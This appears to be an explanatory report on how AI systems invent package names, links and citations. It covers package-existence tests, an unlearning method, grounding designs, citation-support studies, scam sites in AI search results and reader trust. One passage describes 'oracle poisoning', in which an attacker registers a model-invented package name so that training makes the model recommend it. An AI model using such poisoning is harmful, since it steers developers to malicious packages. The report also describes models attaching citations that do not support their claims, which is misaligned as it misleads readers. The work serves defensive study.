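Most of those 90 flags probably weren't hallucinations. Six of the names, including `pil`, `faiss` and `skimage`, are names that correct code uses to import well-known libraries. They account for 54 of the 90 flags, including 36 for `pil` alone. Raj and Sahu don't show that any of the packages was malicious. Their warning is still useful to someone who types `pip install pil`, since that command does not install Pillow.

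An attacker could also learn to pass this kind of test. The number of maintainers a package lists and whether it links to a GitHub page together supplied 82 percent of the classifier's signal, and both are easy to fake. The classifier is therefore more likely to catch careless attackers than careful ones.

### Training a model on the registry's answers

The reversal could do more lasting damage if developers use an existence test to train a model. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method called adaptive unlearning, which trains a model to stop inventing package names. It works in a loop:

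1. The model writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages that the code needs.
2. Software looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's index. This lookup is the "oracle", the judge of which names are valid.
3. Training makes the valid names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while holding the rest of the text close to the model's original behaviour.
4. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five cycles, the model rewords it and the loop continues.

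Training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

1.00 × *K*(valid names) + 1.25 × *P*(invented names) + 1.00 × *K*(all other text)

*K* is small when the model gives the text a high probability. *P* is small when the model gives an invented name a much lower probability than it did before training.

The method reduced the share of invented names in two coding models from DeepSeek, from 21.2 to 2.6 percent in the smaller one and from 27.8 to 6.1 percent in the larger one. The smaller model's average score on coding tests rose slightly, but the larger model's fell from 77.4 to 73.2. The 40 test prompts were rewordings of the 20 training prompts, so the results show that the method works with new wording but don't show whether it works on new tasks.

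Spracklen and colleagues also describe "oracle poisoning", in which an attacker could exploit the method by registering a name the model invented before the developer saves the index. The lookup would then class the name as valid, moving it from the second term of the formula to the first, and training would make the model recommend the attacker's package more often. Nothing in the loop would reveal the problem. They raise this as a limitation and did not test it.

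The oracle can reward an unhelpful name even without an attacker, as one of the paper's own examples shows. For a prompt about Python web frameworks, training pushed the probability of two invented names towards zero and raised that of `uvicorn` and `wsgiref` to near certainty. `uvicorn` is a real package that suits the task, but `wsgiref` is part of Python itself, so nobody needs to install it. The oracle approved it because the name is in the index.

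Poisoned training would also be harder to undo than a wrong test result. Once PyPI removes a malicious package, a live lookup fails again, but a model that has learned to recommend the name will keep doing so until someone retrains it.

Churilov found that packages were published under about 1 percent of invented names within six months, which suggests that accidental poisoning would be rare. But a deliberate attacker wouldn't need many names, because the most common ones account for a large share of what models invent.

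Spracklen and colleagues recommend training only on a copy of the index that someone has audited for hostile registrations. Using an older copy would take less work and would exclude recent attacks, but it would also class new, legitimate packages as invented, as Churilov's earlier versions did, and train the model to avoid them. An audit avoids that trade-off, but the auditor has to judge which registered packages are trustworthy, which an existence test can't determine.

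## Does limiting citations to retrieved pages solve the problem?

Limiting citations to pages that a search returned can keep fabricated links out of an answer if software enforces the limit. Telling the model to respect it isn't enough. Even then, a cited page may not support the claim. In a May 2026 test, nearly half of the citations from leading models did not support the claims they were attached to. The search may also return a scam site, which the software will treat like any other source.

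### How the address gets into the answer

Retrieval grounding means building an answer and its citations from pages the system fetched rather than from the model's memory. Suppose a chatbot searches for Port Ellery's leaf blower ban, and the search tool logs three web addresses.

| Number | Address |
|---|---|
| 1 | `portellery.example/bylaws/2023/leaf-blower-ban` |
| 2 | `elleryherald.example/2022/11/blower-hearing` |
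| 3 | `noiseagency.example/leaf-blowers` |

In the loosest design, software gives the model the text and addresses of the retrieved pages, but the model still writes each link itself, token by token. It will probably copy the city's address correctly, but it could instead write `portellery.example/ordinances/2023/blower-ban`, which the search never returned.

A design with numbered sources takes that job away from the model:

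1. Software numbers the retrieved pages and stores their addresses.
2. The model reads the numbered pages and writes a source number after each claim.
3. Software replaces each number with the stored address. If the model wrote 7 and only three pages exist, the software deletes the number.
4. Software removes any address that the model wrote out in full.

Without step 4, the model could still put a fabricated link in the body of the answer.

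With a log filter, the model writes links freely, and software then deletes every address that isn't in the log. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used such a filter to remove invented addresses before scoring research reports. The result depends on how strictly the software compares addresses. An exact comparison deletes a correct link if a tracking code has been added to it, while comparing only domains would accept the invented `ordinances` page.

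| Design | Can a fabricated link reach the reader? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes addresses | Yes | Wrong address, or a real page that doesn't fit the claim |
| Numbered sources | No, if software also removes written-out addresses | Wrong number, so a real page appears beside the wrong claim |
| Log filter | No, if the whole address must match | A good link disappears, or a real page doesn't fit the claim |

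None of these designs removes dead links, because a search index can list pages that have since gone offline.

Some systems cite a passage instead of a whole page. Onweller and colleagues mention Anthropic's Citations API, a tool for developers that returns the exact position of the cited text within a document. This makes a citation much quicker to check, though the passage may still not support the sentence that cites it.

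In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, 9,196 of the 183,738 cited links had not come from search results. The archive test labeled only 95 of those fabricated, so a log filter would have deleted about 97 links for each probable fabrication. Most of the others were Wikipedia links, and many probably worked. Deleting them is still defensible because the search had not returned those pages, which made the links poor evidence of where the claims came from.

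ChatGPT's newer models mostly cite links that their search returned. The share of cited links that came from search results was 87.5 percent for one of its earliest models and 99.9 percent for GPT-5.2, although it was 91.6 percent for GPT-5 mini. Amani and colleagues call this the "grounding rate", but it measures only where a link came from.

### Invented links in Yelp's support chatbot

Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers customers' questions from about 370 help articles. For each question, software selects up to five articles and puts their full text in the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them. The model still invented links "frequently", though Yelp gives no rate. A model can therefore invent links even when it is given the right pages and told to use nothing else.

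Yelp couldn't ban links from the text because its articles contain many that customers need. Its software now collects the links in the retrieved articles and checks that every link in the answer appears in one of those articles. This extends the log filter to accept links found inside the retrieved pages as well as the pages' own addresses.

The longer log is safe for Yelp, which controls its own help articles. It would be risky on the open web, because anyone whose page appears in the search results could include a hostile link, and the filter would approve it.

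The check also can't help if the search misses the right article. On Yelp's test questions, the top five results included about 94 percent of the relevant articles. When the right article is missing, the model may cite a real help article that answers a different question. Yelp shows prewritten replies instead of generated text for requests about cancellations and reviews, which carry high legal or financial risk.

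### Does the cited page support the claim?

A support check tests whether a cited page backs the sentence that cites it. Onweller and colleagues ran one on research reports from 14 models. Their software split each report into sentences, paired the sentences with their citations and fetched the cited pages for a language model to judge. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain.

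| Model | Questions answered with citations | Link opens | On topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
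| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

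GPT-5.4's citations led to a page on the right topic 93.7 percent of the time, but to a page that supported the claim only 47.7 percent of the time. At least 46 percent of its citations were therefore on topic but did not support the claim. These errors are hard to notice because a reader who skims the page will see the expected subject.

Newer models did not reliably do better. Support fell by 11 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, even as the share of working links rose to almost 100 percent. It also fell by 23 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, but rose by 7 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6.

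The support scores may also be too low for reasons other than the strict judge. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. For the topic test, the judge received at most the first 5,000 characters of a page. If the same limit applied to the support test, which the paper doesn't specify, the judge would have missed any evidence further down. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand.

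OpenAI's models cited the most, and Anthropic's had the best support scores. Onweller and colleagues also conclude from this that models that cite more are less accurate, but a comparison between companies can't establish that. Support scores for Anthropic's models ranged from 52 to 77 percent, and GPT-5.2 scored the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Wu and colleagues found a similar gap in medical answers in the study that introduced SourceCheckup, an automated checker. GPT-4o with search invented no links, but about 30 percent of its individual statements lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

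### Support falls as agents search more

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, support fell much more steeply for GPT-5.4 than for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

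The paper's abstract gives the average drop as about 42 percent, but this figure is in percentage points. GPT-5.4's score fell by 62 points and Claude's by 22, which are 79 percent and 28 percent of their starting scores.

The starting scores, at two calls, may be unreliable. The paper doesn't report how many citations each score covers, and these could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 (11 of them supported) and 5 for Claude (4 supported). The evidence for GPT-5.4's later decline is stronger because its scores at 10 and 150 calls cover at least 98 and 120 citations respectively, judging by the rounding of the published percentages.

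Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model combining many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. This is plausible, but the claims may also have changed. An agent limited to two calls may write a short report with a few general statements, whereas one allowed 150 may include many precise figures, which are harder to support. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to ask for the same claims at every call limit.

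### Claims with no matching citation

Support checks that start from citations miss sentences that have none. Amani and colleagues instead split each answer into single claims. They looked for support for each claim first in the citation right after it, then in the answer's other citations, and then in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited. Claims that none of these sources supported were left as unsupported.

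Depending on the platform and setting, 30 to 46 percent of claims had support in the citation right after them. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent had support only in uncited search results. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in anything the search returned. These shares aren't comparable with the scores from Onweller and colleagues, because they include claims that had no citation and perhaps needed none.

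People who checked a sample of the automated judgments agreed with 93 percent of them. However, the automated judge for each platform came from the same company as the platform, so differences between platforms may partly reflect differences between the judges. A well-supported claim could also look unsupported if the page changed after the chatbot read it.

The researchers also scored the accuracy of the claims from 1 to 5.

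| Where the support was | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation right after the claim | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Uncited search result | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| Nowhere | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims with no support scored lowest on every platform, although Claude's figure is too uncertain to separate from the others. Claims from uncited search results were nearly as accurate as cited claims. Their main defect is that the reader cannot find the page that would confirm them.

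Search doesn't always make an answer more accurate, either. In the controlled test, Amani and colleagues reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, this time with search turned off. Search raised the accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50 for GPT-5.3-chat, from 3.30 to 3.81 for Grok-4.3 and from 2.50 to 3.13 for DeepSeek-v4-flash, but lowered it from 3.41 to 3.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude's drop is small compared with the scoring error, since the automated score came within one point of the typical human score in only 67 percent of the sample.

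### Where errors enter a long report

Many deep research systems consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. At each step, an agent can change a claim or lose its citation.

Hirsch and colleagues compared what each agent wrote with what it had received. They distinguish four errors:

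- The agent adds a claim that its input doesn't support.
- It relies on input that had no citation.
- It uses cited input but leaves out the citation.
- It keeps some of the necessary citations and drops others.

They tested three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions, sampling up to 10 sentences per agent for each question. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with an error.

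| Agent's output | AI-Q (Nvidia) | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher's word-for-word extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | Not tested |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's chapters | No such agent | 61.6% | No such agent |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that handled one page at a time generally did well. AI-Q did less well because each of its summaries combines all the pages returned by a search. The choice of model matters too. TrajectoryKit and MS-Agent both summarise single pages, but TrajectoryKit, which uses a small open model, had far more errors.

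The cited sources supported 58.7 percent of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit's. Of TrajectoryKit's errors, 95 percent were unsupported claims, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. About 89 percent of MS-Agent's were citation errors, and some of its citations pointed to the system's internal notes, which the reader can't open. Numbered sources work only if every agent keeps each number matched to its web page.

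Hirsch and colleagues trace 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator and only 14.8 percent to the researcher, even though the researcher made mistakes more than twice as often. One reason is that many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. Another is that the tracing method starts at the final report, works backwards and stops at the first agent with an error. If the researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7 percent can therefore include errors that began with the researcher.

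The automated labels are also imperfect. They matched the human verdict on 38 of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q.

Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator word-for-word extracts instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. On 50 questions, the share of sentences with adequate support rose from 64.5 percent to 69.7 percent with the extracts and 69.6 percent with the instruction. Each figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance could explain part of the gain. The extracts also raised citation precision, roughly the share of citations that back at least part of their sentence, from 87.6 to 94.1 percent. Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports.

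### A correct citation may not be the model's real source

A citation is correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on that page to make the claim. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched documents.

Suppose the chatbot learned in training that a petrol leaf blower reaches 80 decibels at 15 metres. It writes this from memory, then cites the noise agency's page because the page gives the same figure. The citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this "post-rationalization", and they found that up to 57 percent of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Conversely, a chatbot that reads the page and then writes "80 decibels at the user's ear" has relied on its source but misreported it.

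A correct citation is enough for a reader who wants to confirm one fact. Faithfulness matters more to someone deciding how far to trust the system on the next question. If the agency corrected its figure to 75 decibels, a model that relied on the page would change its answer, but one that answered from memory might repeat the old figure and cite the corrected page for it.

Support checks compare only the claim and the page, so they can't show whether the model used the page or wrote the claim from memory. A claim that Amani and colleagues count as supported by a search result may still have come from the model's memory. A better test is to change the figure in the text given to the model and ask again. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't using the page.

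Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards, so the citations can't show what the answer was based on. If a system selects a passage first and then writes a sentence from it, the sentence is more likely to be faithful to the passage, though the model may still draw on what it learned in training.

### When the search returns a scam site

A retrieved page can also be deceptive. Numbered sources and log filters will accept a phishing page if the search tool returned it, and a support check usually will too. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) describes how a technology journalist got several major search products to name him the best hot dog eater in his profession by publishing a single page on his own website. An answer that cited that page would have a working link to a relevant source that fully supports the claim, even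 though the claim is made up.

Two companies tested how often AI search tools lead people to sites like these.

| | Netcraft, June 2026 | Podqi, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | How to reach account pages at large banks and retailers | Where to buy 151 brands, including from regional sites and other sellers |
| Tools | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity |
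| Answers | 2,905 | 6,795 |
| What counted | Malicious links | Impostor shops, sellers of suspected counterfeits, abandoned domains |
| Answers affected | 1.7% | About 9% |

Netcraft found that about 58 of the 20,706 links (0.28 percent) were malicious. They appeared in about 49 answers. In one Copilot answer, the first link led to a fake Wells Fargo login page. Another tool recommended a fake shop when asked for the official website of Kohl's, an American department store.

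Netcraft contrasts these results with its 2025 login test, in which the main danger was unregistered domains that models had invented, and concludes that the threat has shifted to live sites that attackers control. But the 2025 models had no web search and could only name domains from memory, while the 2026 tools could find whatever attackers had put online. Invented domains may still be a risk wherever a model answers without searching.

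Netcraft also expects attackers to rely increasingly on "generative engine optimization", designing pages so that AI tools will choose them as sources. It cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78 percent of traditional search manipulation, but techniques designed for AI doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. The post doesn't give the original rate or show that anyone had optimised the malicious pages in Netcraft's own test. Those pages may simply have been in the search index. Running the same questions through an ordinary search engine would have shown whether AI tools add to the risk.

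Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiting, got a higher figure because it used a broader definition and asked riskier questions. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Podqi counted every mention of a risky site, even one that came with a warning. Perplexity mentioned such sites in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Of those answers, 57 percent recommended the site, 34 percent mentioned it without comment and 9 percent advised against it, so about one in 20 of all answers recommended a risky site.

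ChatGPT gave the most warnings, in 24 percent of its responses according to Landymore (2026) in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, though this can only mean 24 percent of those that included a risky site.

Questions about regional shops and international delivery led to risky sites most often, in 16 percent of answers. According to Antipov, the chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none, and Perplexity presented an unrelated site as the official Stüssy store and vouched for its goods. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for smaller ones, which matches the pattern in Netcraft's 2025 test.

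The abandoned domains Podqi counted were not yet scams, but a fraudster could register them later. A similar problem has already occurred with defunct shops. TechSpot reports that the scam-checking service Ask Silver found cloned versions of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, in ChatGPT's shopping results.

The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12 to 7 percent between Podqi's two rounds of testing, both in September, so such figures evidently go out of date quickly. Both companies wrote their own test questions and sell services to combat this kind of fraud. Neither measured how many people followed the links or lost money.

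Yelp's chatbot avoids hostile search results by retrieving only from the company's own help centre. A general search tool can't do that without giving up most of the web, but it could apply a similar restriction to the riskiest questions. For example, it could take bank login links only from a list of addresses that the banks have confirmed.

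## Do citations make readers trust answers they have not checked?

Citations make readers trust AI answers slightly more, and most readers never open the cited sources. In an experiment with 4,927 people, one broken link in an answer did not measurably lower trust. But real, relevant sources help some readers reject wrong answers.

### How much trust a citation adds

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one per answer and others saw five. The citations were either pages that Google returned for the answer or random pages from other people's questions.

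Trust averaged 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could be chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the increase held even when the citations were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In the regression, citations add 0.39 points, but 0.27 of that is lost when they are random. Answers with random citations therefore come out only about 0.13 points above answers with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

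Much of the penalty for random citations probably reflects chance differences between the groups, which also makes the gain from citations less certain. Participants saw each citation as a bracketed number and had to move the mouse over it to see the address. They did this for 9.8 percent of the answers with citations. For the rest, they could not tell relevant citations from random ones. To lower the average by 0.27, participants would have had to rate the answers whose random citations they inspected almost 3 points lower. Their ratings of those answers averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 below the average for all cited answers.

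*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger and better controlled experiment with 4,927 Americans. Participants rated Google's AI answers to nine fixed questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. When the same answer included references, trust rose by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share the answer rose by 0.12.

Li and Aral also replaced one reference in some answers with a broken or irrelevant link. Trust fell by 0.02 points with a broken link and by 0.01 with an irrelevant one, and neither change was statistically significant. The 95 percent interval for broken links excludes a fall of more than about 0.05 points, so that estimate is fairly precise. The interval for irrelevant links runs from −0.14 to 0.12, so an irrelevant link could have cancelled the whole benefit of having references.

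Li and Aral replaced only one reference per answer, so their experiment doesn't show how people react when every reference is invented. They go too far when they write in the abstract that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated".

*Search Arena* (2025) analyses which answers people prefer from search-augmented models. People preferred answers with more cited claims, and the association was almost as strong when the citations were irrelevant to the claims (a coefficient of 0.27) as when they supported them (0.29). This suggests that people reward citations without checking them, although answers with many citations may also be better in other ways.

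### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. Of their 68,879 distinct Google searches, 18 percent produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of those visits, and on 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

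Pew couldn't see the exact pages people saw, so it repeated the searches in April. It recorded at most three links from each summary and would have missed some clicks. The comparison between 8 and 15 percent also isn't an experiment, and the type of search could explain some of the difference, because Google shows summaries mostly for questions and long searches. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), apparently based on the same data, found that the difference remained after controlling for features of the search.

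Studies of chatbots are much smaller. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Click rates were below 25 percent for every chatbot, yet satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that recorded clicks as people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. In one, 16 people explained their thinking aloud as they worked. In the other, 308 people worked alone online.

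| Study | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, everyday searches | Clicking a link in the AI summary | 1% |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% |
| Ouyang and Narechania, ChatGPT | Clicking a reference | About 12% |
| Kim and colleagues, online | Clicking at least one source | 25.8% |
| Kim and colleagues, thinking aloud | Clicking a source | 63.8% |

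People clicked more when their task was to find the right answer, and most when they had to explain their thinking. People therefore probably click less often in everyday use than they did in these experiments. None of these studies recorded how often people open links in their own chatbot conversations.

### What a low click rate means

A reader who doesn't open a link may be careless, but may also already know the answer, recognise the source, check elsewhere or not care about the claim. Pew also found that people ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with a summary and 16 percent of pages without one. Some had probably found what they needed, and others may have left with a wrong answer.

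Survey evidence on how often people check AI answers is mixed. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a survey by the consulting firm EY in which fewer than one in three users verify AI content. But Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users and found that most verify answers at least some of the time, mainly by doing their own searches or inspecting the sources. The two results are compatible if many people check only occasionally.

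In the online experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants were no more likely to open a source when the chatbot's answer was wrong than when it was right. When the chatbot gave only a short answer, they opened a source 27.9 percent of the time if the answer was wrong and 28.2 percent if it was right. When it also gave an explanation, the figures were 22.1 and 25.0 percent. However, the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so readers might spot errors more easily on familiar subjects.

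### When sources help readers catch errors

The same experiment is good evidence in favour of citations. Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT to generate correct and incorrect answers, presented them as the work of a fictional chatbot, and varied whether each came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. All the links led to real, relevant pages. The table shows how often participants agreed with the chatbot.

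| Chatbot's answer | Without sources | With sources |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Wrong, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Right, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Right, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. The rows with explanations are more realistic, because chatbots usually explain their answers. In those rows, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 6 points, but more than three quarters of participants still agreed.

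When the chatbot was wrong, participants who opened a source got the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for those who had sources but didn't open them. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference. Even after opening a relevant page, most participants gave the wrong answer.

Sources also made people more confident when the chatbot was wrong. When the chatbot gave no explanation, adding sources raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of that increase came from people who had found the right answer, but others may have become more confident in a wrong one.

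Citations may help readers more if the evidence is easier to inspect than a web page. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a small window showing the steps behind a claim about data. With these citations, readers tended to see correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that matches each claim in an answer to evidence from research papers. Its 26 participants trusted the model less, but they did not rely on it significantly less.

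### What would a "verified" mark add?

None of these experiments tested a mark showing that software had checked a link. The closest test was in another part of Li and Aral's study, where text was highlighted in green if Google had found similar content elsewhere and in orange if it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange.

Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points below those with both colours. If half the answers had only orange, those with both colours must have scored about the same as answers with no highlighting. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they never showed answers with only green highlighting, which would have been closest to a "verified" mark.

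Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels and source labels on 5,151 people. The labels slightly affected how people judged an answer, but the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is only mildly reassuring, because chatbot users are rarely told whether an answer is right.

In their interviews, one of the eight participants took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Another took it to mean that the answer matched its source. Readers could easily misread a mark that means only "this link opens" in the same ways.

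A label's wording and the person behind the check also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that the form of an uncertainty label changed how often people clicked links or searched for themselves. In *Verified, not generated* (2026), university students relied on an "expert-verified" label on AI study materials instead of checking the materials themselves, but they knew the verifier from their tutorials. The paper warns that such a label can remain after the checks become cursory, and recommends recording who checked what and when.

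### The implied truth effect

Labelling some items can change how people see the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed 5,271 people a mix of true and false news headlines. Some participants saw tags on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a false headline's accuracy rating from 0.220 to 0.187. But ratings also rose from 0.220 to 0.229 for untagged false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. The unwanted increase was about a third as large as the intended decrease.

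Pennycook and colleagues show that a rational reader would make the same inference. A simplified version of their model assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes. Let *p* be the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and *c* the chance that someone has checked it. If the headline has no warning, the belief becomes

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If a reader starts out 50 percent sure that a headline is true (*p*) and 75 percent of false headlines get a label (*c*), the reader should be 80 percent sure of a headline without a label. If true headlines also get a label, a missing label means only that nobody has checked the headline, and the reader's belief stays at 50 percent.

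A second experiment tested this prediction by asking 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, they would consider sharing 29.8 percent of the false headlines. When three quarters of the false headlines had a "FALSE" stamp, that figure fell to 16.1 percent for the stamped ones but rose to 36.2 percent for the unstamped ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps to checked true headlines brought the figure for unstamped false headlines slightly below 29.8 percent.

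The warnings still reduced sharing of false headlines overall, from 29.8 to about 21 percent. If both effects stayed the same size, putting warnings on fewer than about a third of the false headlines would do more harm than good. But the side effect would probably shrink if readers knew that few headlines had been checked.

The closest parallel for citations is a chatbot that flags failed links and leaves the rest unmarked. Readers may take an unmarked link as evidence for the claim, although the check shows only that the link opens. In the earlier example of 1,000 links, deleting the failures raised the share of sound links from 63 to 70 percent, so readers should trust the remaining links only slightly more.

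Marking some links as "verified" would be more like the "TRUE" stamps and might make unmarked links seem less reliable. The main danger would then be that readers misunderstand what the mark covers. If software silently deletes bad links, readers see no label, so the effect may not arise unless they know about the check. These are extrapolations from political headlines, which people judged one at a time, to citations inside an answer.

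### Is a broken link a useful warning?

Readers who click a broken link can see that something is wrong, but they may not notice a problem when a working link leads to an irrelevant page. Removing broken links could therefore make an answer look more reliable while leaving its unsupported claims in place.

This argument is persuasive when someone checks every reference, as opposing lawyers often do in court. A real case that doesn't support a lawyer's point takes longer to expose than an invented one, because someone has to read it.

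The argument is much weaker for ordinary readers, because a broken link usually looks like any other until someone clicks it. If an answer has four links, one of them broken, and 10 percent of readers open one link at random, only 2.5 percent of readers will find the broken one. At the 1 percent click rate for Google's summaries, only 0.25 percent would find it. Even those readers can't tell whether the link is fabricated or merely dead.

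Li and Aral looked for signs that people noticed bad references. They expected participants to notice them most often in the first answer, where people spent the most time and clicked the most. But participants whose first answer contained a bad reference did not have significantly less trust in that answer or in the answers overall.

The harm also depends on what replaces the broken link. Deleting it may leave a claim with no citation, which readers can see without clicking. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected the chatbot's answer when it gave no sources. Replacing the link with a working page that doesn't support the claim removes that warning too, and the citation slightly increases readers' trust.

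Nobody appears to have directly measured whether broken links make readers more likely to believe unsupported claims. A suitable experiment would show people the same unsupported claims with broken links, with no links, and with working but irrelevant links, then compare how many people believed them. Kim and colleagues presume that junk or broken links would not help readers and might make answers look more trustworthy, but they tested only good links.

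Li and Aral's result suggests that repairing one broken link would barely change the average reader's trust. But they did not specifically select wrong answers, and they measured trust rather than mistakes. Any harm would fall mainly on the few readers who click, so an average across all readers could easily hide it.

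## How should a link, reference or package name be verified?

Full verification means checking that a link, reference or package exists, is the one named, belongs to the right person or organisation, supports the claim, and will still be there later. Software can help with the first two checks, but many of its warnings are false alarms, so a person should look into each one before calling a reference invented.

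| Failure | Checks it can pass | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented path or paper | None | Existence |
| Dead page | None | Existence (an archived copy may show that the page was once real) |
| Real identifier on the wrong paper | Existence | Identity |
| Impostor site or package | Existence and often identity | Ownership |
| Relevant page without the stated fact | Existence, identity and ownership | Support |
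| Page that someone later edits or deletes | All four on the day | Comparison with a saved copy |

The later checks take more work. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, suggest that examiners check the existence and publication details of every reference in a dissertation, but read only a selection of the sources, starting with those behind the central claims. That suits an examiner with a hundred references to check. Someone reading an answer from a chatbot with web search should probably start by checking whether each page supports the sentence that cites it, because most of the links will open and the common fault is a page that doesn't. A reader who finds the stated fact on a site they already know and trust has answered the first four questions at once.

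### Web pages

1. Open the link and read the domain in the address bar, because a redirect may have led to a different site.
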